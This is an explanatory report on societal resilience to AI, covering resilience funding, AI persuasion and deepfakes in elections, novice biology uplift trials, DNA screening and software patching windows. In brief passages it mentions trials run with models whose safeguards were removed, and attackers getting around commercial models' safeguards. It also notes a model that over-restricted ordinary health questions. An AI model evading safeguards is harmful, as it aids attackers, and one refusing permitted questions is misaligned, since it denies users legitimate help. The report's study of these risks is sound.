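That experience is still useful for measures such as offline copies, which work the same way with or without AI. It is less useful where AI changes the number or speed of attacks, because a response team that handles two attacks a month well may not cope with 20. A hospital could run an exercise to test whether its team would cope.

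### Attention and money

Researchers now take resilience more seriously, although the evidence is thin. It has its own section in the Singapore Consensus, the research agenda overseen by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

The new section calls for research on monitoring how people use AI, responding to incidents and building infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify them. Some of this research would supply the data that indicators now lack. For example, the section proposes shared reporting of AI incidents, noting that competing aircraft manufacturers already pool their accident data. It also says that societies need practice to become resilient but have few chances to get it, and recommends treating the current wave of AI-assisted cyber threats as preparation for worse ones. It does not try to measure any country's resilience.

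Funding has grown too, although the largest sums need some unpacking.

| Source | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting societal systems |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| OpenAI Foundation, grants in preparation | More than $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people |
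| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion | Access to its own cyber models at reduced prices, training, support and partnerships |
| OpenAI Foundation, "in the years ahead" | $25 billion | AI resilience and curing diseases together |

The first three figures come from the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues. The Foundation's figures come from Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, which also mentions plans to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the following year. Part of the resilience money will pay for research on making models truthful and controllable, which is valuable but changes the AI rather than preparing society for it.

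The $1 billion in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* is for people who protect essential services. Its value depends partly on how OpenAI prices its own products, so it is not comparable to a cash grant of the same size. OpenAI also made grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

Far more money is going into AI itself. The pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data centres average $125 billion a year, so the Foundation's $130 million in grants equals about 0.1% of one year's pledges. Total AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, according to the Singapore Consensus.

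The comparison shows the industry's priorities, but not how much resilience spending would be enough. It also leaves out most of what protects people, because almost none of the money in the budgets of hospitals, public health agencies and corporate security teams is labelled as AI spending. A country could therefore be well prepared for AI without having spent anything on "AI resilience".

### Whether any indicator predicts harm

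No one has shown that countries or companies with better results on these indicators suffer less harm from AI. Gandhi and colleagues call their selection "indicative only" and want future work to explain why each indicator is included. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or milder incidents, but have not done so. The Australian findings are therefore a reasonable guide to what needs fixing, but a country's good score would not justify a developer weakening a safeguard.

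Covid-19 gave reason for caution about preparedness rankings. In October 2019, the first Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second out of 195 countries. Both then had far more Covid-19 deaths per head than Australia, which had ranked fourth. This does not prove the index worthless, since Australia had the advantage of being an island that could close its borders, but it shows that a country can have laboratories, plans and trained staff and still respond badly.

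A proper test would compare scores recorded before a shock with what happened afterwards. The CrowdStrike failure could be used to test indicators of cyber coping capacity, because the same faulty update reached many countries at once. Researchers could check whether countries with better scores before July 2024 restored their services sooner, after adjusting for how many computers ran the software. The indicators would also have to predict recovery better than national income alone, since rich countries tend to do well on most of them. AI did not cause the failure, but indicators that could not predict recovery from it would be unlikely to predict recovery from an AI-assisted attack.

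Tests that rely on reported attacks are harder to interpret. In the Australian data, 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyber incident, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. Criminals may attack Australian firms more often, or those firms may be better at noticing attacks, in which case the higher figure would reflect a strength.

The same problem is worse in the test that Simons and colleagues propose for companies, because one of its indicators is whether a company discloses incidents. If one company has 50 incidents and reports 40, and another of the same size has 200 and reports 20, a database of public reports would make the more open company look twice as dangerous, although it had a quarter as many incidents. Researchers would need figures that the companies do not control, such as insurance claims or customer reports.

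There have been too few biological and chemical attacks to study, so the best substitute may be an unannounced drill. Assessors could score a group of hospitals on training and stockpiles, send in actors simulating the symptoms of nerve agent poisoning, and time how long the staff take to recognise it. If the hospitals with better scores were no faster, the assessors would need different indicators.

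## AI-generated content in elections

Researchers have more chances to check forecasts about elections than forecasts about chemical attacks, because elections happen on known dates and officials count the votes. Before 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections, many people forecast that generative AI would mislead voters on a large scale. The evidence on what models can do and the evidence from experiments with users are now strong, but the evidence about election results is much weaker.

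### What current models can produce

Campaigns can use AI to make pictures, sound and video, including deepfakes, which show a person saying or doing something that never happened. In January 2024 a political consultant used an imitation of President Biden's voice in phone calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. By 2026 campaigns were using synthetic video in advertisements. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

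AI can also argue with voters one at a time. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use it for text conversations with the public (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

Developers' safeguards cannot prevent all of this, because small models that anyone can download can also be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used one model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small Llama model at each turn. This raised the Llama model's effect on people's opinions from about 6 percentage points to 9, at least matching a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

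### How far a conversation moves opinion

Most of these experiments have the same design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. The researchers then compare their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked better, but made some of them less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

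Opinions about well-known candidates were harder to change than opinions about a ballot measure. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an American experiment by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved support by two or three points. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had firm views on the subject.

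The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also included human persuaders. AI moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for randomly recruited members of the public. The debaters had chosen the issues, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI was still more persuasive than the debaters after they had practised against it.

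AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. When it had to reply at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect just after the conversation | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month |
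| US presidential candidates, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 2–3 points | About a third left after one month |
| AI against human persuaders on British policy issues, 2026 | 2,782 in the follow-up | AI 12.9 points, humans 7.3 | AI 1.9 points, humans 0.4, after 5 to 10 months |
| British petitions, 2026 | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 points more likely to sign | Not reported |

The petition figures come from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which participants signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign often needs its own supporters to turn out, so a test that measures only opinions could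 miss much of AI's effect on an election.

### From a paid study to a campaign

Researchers pay participants to read what a chatbot writes, but most voters would probably never open a conversation with one, and those who did could leave at any time. Participants in the 2025 experiments averaged seven exchanges when they needed only two to be paid, which suggests that some found the conversation interesting. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study, and a campaign would have to attract people who had not, including those who dislike politics.

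*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on how strongly a message persuades each person and too little on how many people it reaches. Suppose a chatbot in a state with five million voters changes the votes of 3% of the people who talk to it. If only 1% of voters talk to it, it changes 1,500 votes. A television advertisement that reaches four million voters and changes only one vote in 1,000 changes 4,000.

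The effect of a conversation in September will also have partly faded by November, and voters will have heard from the other side, which may have its own chatbot. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 on a 100-point scale will probably still vote for the opponent, so a shift of a few points is not equivalent to a few per cent of the vote. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The chatbot experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can persuade people who pay attention to it, but they don't show how many votes it would change in a campaign.

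### Warnings and findings in 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the following two years. That year Bernardi and colleagues described how synthetic media could mislead voters and thereby lead to political instability, but they made no claim about how likely this was.

Later studies found much less than the warnings had suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 cases of AI use in elections collected by *WIRED* magazine. Half involved no intent to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, however, and the figure covers only what the fact-checkers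 found.

Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably altered the American presidential result, but attributed this to a lack of data on how such material affected voters' behaviour. The 2024 record is good evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, in which deepfakes would overwhelm ordinary campaigning, but it does not rule out a small effect in a close race.

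### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterms of November 2026, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). This was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which was only about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the advertisements.

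The total is a poor measure of deception, because an advertisement with an AI-generated sunset can count in the same way as one with a fabricated confession. It covers the cost of promoting the advertisements, and campaigns would probably have spent much of that money on conventional ones.

Most of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that American researchers who track political advertising had identified 164 AI advertisements by early September, up from 33 in May, and that 69% of the 164 had no disclaimer. By 11 October the researchers had found 220 videos, and Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of them made no disclosure. The true share may be higher, because the team found some AI advertisements by searching for disclaimers, while those without one had to attract a journalist's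 attention or look artificial to a trained coder to be found.

No federal law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated political ads. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the missing disclosures on a patchwork of state laws.

Evidence about how AI-generated content affects voters is limited. *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026) reports that 43% of voters in an October poll said AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign. People can report only the deceptions they later discovered, so the figure leaves out the most successful fakes. It may also include people who wrongly decided that a genuine advertisement was fake. Someone can also believe a fake without changing their vote.

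After the election, NPR published *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans, whose side had bought most of the AI advertisements, lost heavily, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. These results are weak evidence that the advertisements did not sway voters, because the president's party usually loses ground in midterms and a candidate who won by four points might have won by five without the advertisements. No one appears to have published a controlled study of how the 2026 advertisements affected votes.

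### Three explanations for a small effect

The harm may look small because the capability mattered less than people feared. Campaigns could already mislead voters with edited clips, false captions and actors, and most voters in a national race have made up their minds. To test this, researchers could make two versions of an advertisement with the same message, one using AI and one using conventional methods, and show each to a randomly chosen group of voters. If both had the same effect, the marginal risk from AI video would be close to zero, apart from any risk from the extra advertisements that cheaper production allowed.

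Adaptation may also have worked, either because journalists exposed the worst fakes quickly or because voters learned to doubt what they saw. If so, people without these protections should be easier to mislead. Researchers could test this by withholding a label or a correction from a random half of viewers, or by comparing similar states with and without disclosure laws. Disclosure can hardly explain a small effect in 2026, since most of the known advertisements carried no disclaimer. Voters' scepticism might, but nobody has measured how much it protected them.

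The third possibility is that AI did change votes and the researchers missed it. A one-point effect can decide a close race but is very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 51% support at the usual standard of statistical significance, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would almost certainly miss it. Campaigns could test for such an effect by withholding an advertisement from randomly chosen areas and comparing the official results, but they have little reason to publish what they learn.

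The first explanation has the best support for the deepfakes of 2024, because researchers examined individual cases and found that most could have been made without AI. There is too little evidence to choose between the explanations for the advertisements of 2026. Even less is known about persuasive chatbots, since private conversations leave no public record like the one Wesleyan used to count advertisements. An assessor who extrapolated from the persuasion experiments would probably have overestimated the danger in the 2024 elections, but the 2024 findings are a poor reason to conclude that chatbots will be harmless in 2028.

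### Labels, warnings and other defences

The adaptations that Bernardi and colleagues suggest for elections range from criminal penalties to rerunning the vote. Researchers have since tested some of them.

Labeling a message as AI-generated does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved participants' views by 9.74 points on average. Some messages were labeled as written by AI or by a human, and 94.6% of participants who saw a label believed it. The labels did not significantly affect how far participants' views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

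This result may not apply to deepfakes. A good argument for a tax cut is just as good if a machine wrote it, so readers had little reason to discount it. Viewers who see a label on a fabricated speech learn that the candidate never gave it, which is a reason to ignore it. Regulators therefore need separate trials with deceptive video. These should include unlabelled fakes, because labelling some items can make people trust the rest.

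Campaigns also have a reason to avoid labeling AI-generated content. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment with about 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain, describes a penalty for campaigns that use AI to contact voters. If voters disapprove of AI but find its messages just as convincing, a campaign does best by using AI without disclosing it, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work.

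Warning people before they talk to a chatbot looks more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned participants to a warning or a control condition before a chatbot tried to change their views. Across two studies, with 1,992 and 1,216 participants, the warning cut the persuasive effect by about 46%, a large reduction for such a simple measure. But participants talked to the chatbot in the same session as the warning, and a voter who saw it in September might have forgotten it by election day.

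A camera or editing program can attach a provenance mark, a signed record of where a file came from, which a newsroom can use to show that its footage is authentic. A missing mark proves little, because most genuine files do not have one either. The marks are more useful for confirming official footage than for exposing fakes, and they would do little to show whether a secret phone recording of a candidate taking a bribe is real.

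Automatic detectors can flag more genuine clips than fakes when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 political clips, of which 100 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips will flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine clips, so about 85% of the flagged clips will be genuine. Journalists could use such a tool to decide what to examine first, but a platform that deleted everything it flagged would mostly remove genuine clips.

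Punishment has had mixed results. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million, but a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Punishment is also of little use against someone in a country that will not extradite them.

Rerunning an election is the most drastic remedy. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated social media campaign for the candidate who had come first. The court objected, among other things, to the undisclosed use of digital technology and AI. Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round when the court ruled. The country voted again in May 2025, without that candidate on the ballot. A rerun gives voters another chance, but it also cancels millions of honest votes, and a court has to decide without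 knowing how many people the manipulation persuaded. If courts annulled elections readily, a losing side could plant evidence of manipulation to get a second attempt.

### The liar's dividend

Teaching people that anything might be fake also helps politicians who want to deny something true. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. Thousands of people had been there, and other photographs and videos showed the same crowd.

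The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians can regain support by dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. Participants learned of the scandal, and some then read the politician's denial. Politicians who denied the scandal regained some support when the evidence was a written report, but largely failed to when the evidence was a video. The experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, so false denials of video evidence may work better now. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by repeating the experiments.

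Suspicion can also make people reject accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was instructed to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, without inventing evidence. It was less persuasive when participants had reason to think it was politically biased. A campaign could exploit this by accusing an accurate chatbot of bias.

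Trials of media literacy need to measure trust in true material as well as resistance to false material. Suppose people see ten genuine clips and ten fakes. Before a lesson they believe eight genuine clips and five fakes, and afterwards they believe five genuine clips and two fakes. If the trial counted only the fakes, the lesson would look like a clear success. But people judge 13 of the 20 clips correctly both before and after the lesson, and afterwards they doubt half of the genuine ones. A better lesson would teach them how to check a particular clip, for example by looking for other recordings of the same event.

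## AI help with biological weapons

Biological attacks are too rare to provide much evidence about how AI changes the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that a study of AI help with a real weapon could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers usually set harmless tasks that require similar skills. They use these tasks to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they already had.

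### What developers concluded from written tests

The earliest warnings came from tests of the models alone. In one test, expert virologists answered questions about why laboratory work in their own specialties had gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude models went from below expert level to comfortably above it on a virology troubleshooting test within a year.

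A model with such scores has knowledge that biologists usually acquire through years of work. Developers could not establish before release whether an untrained person could use that knowledge, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution. By September 2026 Anthropic was more certain. It judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but it did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

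Some newer tests are closer to everyday laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Older tests often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, so they may leave out the failed experiments and unclear images that biologists deal with most days. The new test should be a better guide to what a model can do, but it still doesn't measure what a novice could do with the model's help.

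### Novices at a computer

In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers. Bengio and colleagues describe AI's help in this trial as substantial, although with groups this small one or two able people could change the result. In an earlier exercise of the same kind, Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

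Zhang and colleagues ran a broader study in which novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, either with several 2025 models or with the internet alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, novices answered only 5% of the questions correctly without AI and 17% with it. The models alone did better than the novices using them.

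An assessor relying on these studies would expect AI to help a beginner a great deal, but all the participants worked at desks rather than in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

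Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The main measure of success was completing a core sequence of three tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
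|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome, and so few people succeeded that the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the internet group's to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

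The other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and it had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because they chose it after seeing the main results, but the two are compatible.

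The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the work and had a seat on its advisory board. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed it blind, which left little room for a sponsor to influence the result.

The trial makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for novices like these. Experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests, had overestimated both the novices and the models. Before the results came out, they predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

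### Why high scores did not become laboratory success

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. A beginner may understand a written instruction and still carry it out badly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video shows how a skilled person does the work.

Wrong answers from the models also mattered, perhaps more than the first analysis suggested. One part of the trial required participants to choose materials and a method before starting lab work. The models should have been good at this part because it was done at a computer. Hong and colleagues counted 56 AI users who requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so poor laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle.

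Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and chat records. They found that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The 29 may have been the most able participants, so better advice might not have brought the others up to 41%. Even so, the models' mistakes explain some of the failures that people had attributed to poor manual skill.

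An expert might have caught those mistakes. Novices often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and may not know what to ask next. Experts write most test questions, using technical language and including the relevant facts. But in the trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. People in the Oxford medical-advice trial similarly struggled to work out what to tell a chatbot. The heaviest AI users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

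The participants seem to have noticed this. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What newer models may change

The trial tested models that first came out more than a year ago, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the older models' consequential mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. Both changes would help a novice more than an expert, who can write a better question and spot a bad answer.

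No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's uplift trials of its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which biologists with PhDs wrote plans for demanding virology problems. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although the graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. The trials had only 33 participants, but the result suggests that trained people can benefit considerably, and they already have many of the practical skills that the novices lacked. A trial of novices could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

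Machines may also take over some of the practical work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of the breakdowns. Its creators did not test whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous. But if such laboratories become common, a lack of laboratory skill will be less of a barrier than it was in Active Site's trial.

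A repeat of the trial should include people with a year or two of biology training as well as novices, and it should be larger. With success rates near 6%, 150 participants are too few to detect a doubling reliably, and a second inconclusive result would not help anyone decide what to release.

### DNA screening, outbreak detection and protective equipment

Even a capable attacker with a good AI model has to obtain materials, and the damage then depends on how quickly other people notice and protect themselves. Society has a chance to intervene at each of these points.

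The first safeguard is **DNA synthesis screening**, which means checking each order placed with a DNA supplier for dangerous sequences and verifying who the customer is. Screening can stop someone from turning a design on a computer into a physical organism. Coverage is incomplete, and in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was still urging governments to require screening by DNA suppliers and by makers of machines that produce DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) lists worldwide screening among its research priorities.

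The share of orders screened can also overstate the protection. Even if suppliers with 90% of the market check their customers, an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Screening software can also miss dangerous orders. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening tools had missed some harmful proteins redesigned by AI. After a quick update, the tools caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work, although the exercise took place entirely on computers.

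**Outbreak detection** works after a release, between the first infections and a large epidemic. Hospitals and laboratories mostly look for diseases they already know about. Newer systems are meant to be "pathogen-agnostic", looking for any unusual organism, including one nobody has seen before. In its framework, Anthropic calls on governments to establish and fund such systems, so they are far from complete. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses Covid-19 as a stress test to diagnose failures in existing monitoring.

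Early warning can be very valuable when a disease spreads from person to person. If infections double every four days, a health ministry that notices an outbreak 12 days sooner can act when an eighth as many people are infected. But early warning only helps if governments act on it, and in 2020 several hesitated despite ample warning. Nobody knows how well the new systems would work against a deliberate release, because none has been used against one.

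**Stockpiles and protective equipment** reduce the number of people who fall ill or die. A well-fitted respirator filters particles from the air whatever organism they carry, and cleaner indoor air helps in much the same way. Anthropic suggests stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers, who would have to keep the power and water running. The physical principle is sound, but it is less clear whether there would be enough respirators, whether they would fit, and whether people would wear them for months.

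Stocks are uneven, and one assessment found that even wealthy Australia's medical stocks were generally too small. Drugs are a weaker defence against an unfamiliar virus. Antivirals that work against many viruses still need to be developed, according to Bengio and colleagues. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was a record.

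All three defences take time to build. Anthropic writes that the most important investments in resilience take years and that nobody can make them during a crisis. The Singapore Consensus says that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds for biology, the adaptation buffer is much shorter than the time the defences need.

### Whether to count on these barriers

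Bengio and colleagues report that some experts would lower the risk estimate because they think novices would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Active Site's trial supports this view, even though it was in some ways easier than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or combine the separate tasks into one project.

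Forecasters also expect the barriers to limit how much AI raises the risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. This would follow if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the current risk, and the risk from novices grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same (0.75 + 1.25 = 2). The estimate is a judgement about an event with hardly any precedents, so it is mainly useful for showing that uplift in a laboratory and risk to the public are different quantities.

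Others think it reckless to rely on inexperience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes basic laboratory skills, which people can pick up in days with supervision or weeks without it, from expert judgement, which takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard. Yet only one in 15 of that group completed the core sequence, so learning the separate skills was evidently not enough for most people.

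The scale and permanence of the harm give their side a stronger argument. After a fraudster steals some money, a bank can improve its defences. Anthropic's framework points out that a released organism reproduces, spreads and evolves, so a small breach can become a large one without further effort from the attacker. A barrier that stops nearly everyone may therefore not be enough.

Estimates of how well several barriers work together can also be badly wrong. Suppose three barriers each stop 90% of attackers and fail independently. One attacker in 1,000 would get past all three. Now suppose that one attacker in 100 is skilled or well connected enough to get past every barrier, while the other 99 face the same odds as before. About 11 in 1,000 would then get past all three, 11 times as many as before. Each barrier would still stop about 89% of attackers, so testing each one separately would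 hardly reveal the difference.

Both sides can be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Someone estimating the most likely outcome should take the barriers into account, and the people who inferred a large danger from written tests of mid-2025 models probably overestimated what novices could do with those models. Someone deciding whether to remove a model's safeguards has to consider the harm each kind of mistake could do. Removing a needed safeguard could contribute to a pandemic, while keeping an unnecessary one mostly inconveniences people with legitimate questions.

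Biology safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, but developers can reduce the inconvenience. Claude Fable 5 used to switch to a weaker model when users asked about some ordinary health and educational matters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The company kept strong biology safeguards for general users of the models it released in November and let biomedical organisations apply for a version with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With the inconvenience reduced in these ways, the present barriers to making biological weapons are a poor reason to drop the safeguards.

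Safeguards on commercial chatbots address only part of the problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. Once anyone can download a tool or model with a dangerous capability, society will rely on DNA screening, outbreak detection and respirators, whether or not they are ready.

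## Finding software and encryption flaws before attackers do

Programmers can sometimes fix a dangerous software flaw within days, whereas society needs years to stockpile respirators. Such a flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files. Developers fix it with an update called a patch. If they find the flaw first and users install the patch in time, an attacker who discovers it later can't use it against those users.

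### The adaptation buffer

The time available for this work is called the adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments should make the most of this time instead of trying to block the spread of dangerous capabilities indefinitely.

Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner expects falling costs to make permanent controls ineffective. A task that needs a world-class computing centre today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

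Toner does favour short delays, which developers can create by keeping new models private at first. Better forecasts also lengthen the buffer, because defenders can start sooner. She admits that the buffer may still be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

For a single flaw, the idea comes down to two dates:

exposure = date the patch is installed − date attackers gain the capability

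If the answer is negative, the defenders won. The table follows one flaw found on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The two weeks for writing a patch is the average for serious flaws that Mythos found, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The installation times come from Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches, which covered flaws already under attack. The 30 days for checking is an assumption.

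| Event | Time taken | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A defender finds the flaw | | 7 April 2026 |
| The defender checks and reports it | 30 days | 7 May 2026 |
| The software's developers publish a patch | 2 weeks | 21 May 2026 |
| Half of organisations have installed it | 55 days | 15 July 2026 |
| All but 8% have installed it | A year after the patch | 21 May 2027 |

Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If the gap is three months, attackers gain the capability on 7 July 2026. The typical organisation is then exposed for eight days, and the slowest 8% for more than ten months. If the gap is 12 months, the typical organisation is safe almost nine months before attackers gain the capability, but the slowest 8% are still exposed for at least six weeks.

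These dates are rough. The 3-to-12-month range covers many abilities, and hacking may be at either end. Attackers could also gain the capability sooner by stealing a model or getting around a commercial model's safeguards. Even so, the example shows that an average can mislead, because a buffer long enough for most organisations can leave the slowest ones open to attack for months.

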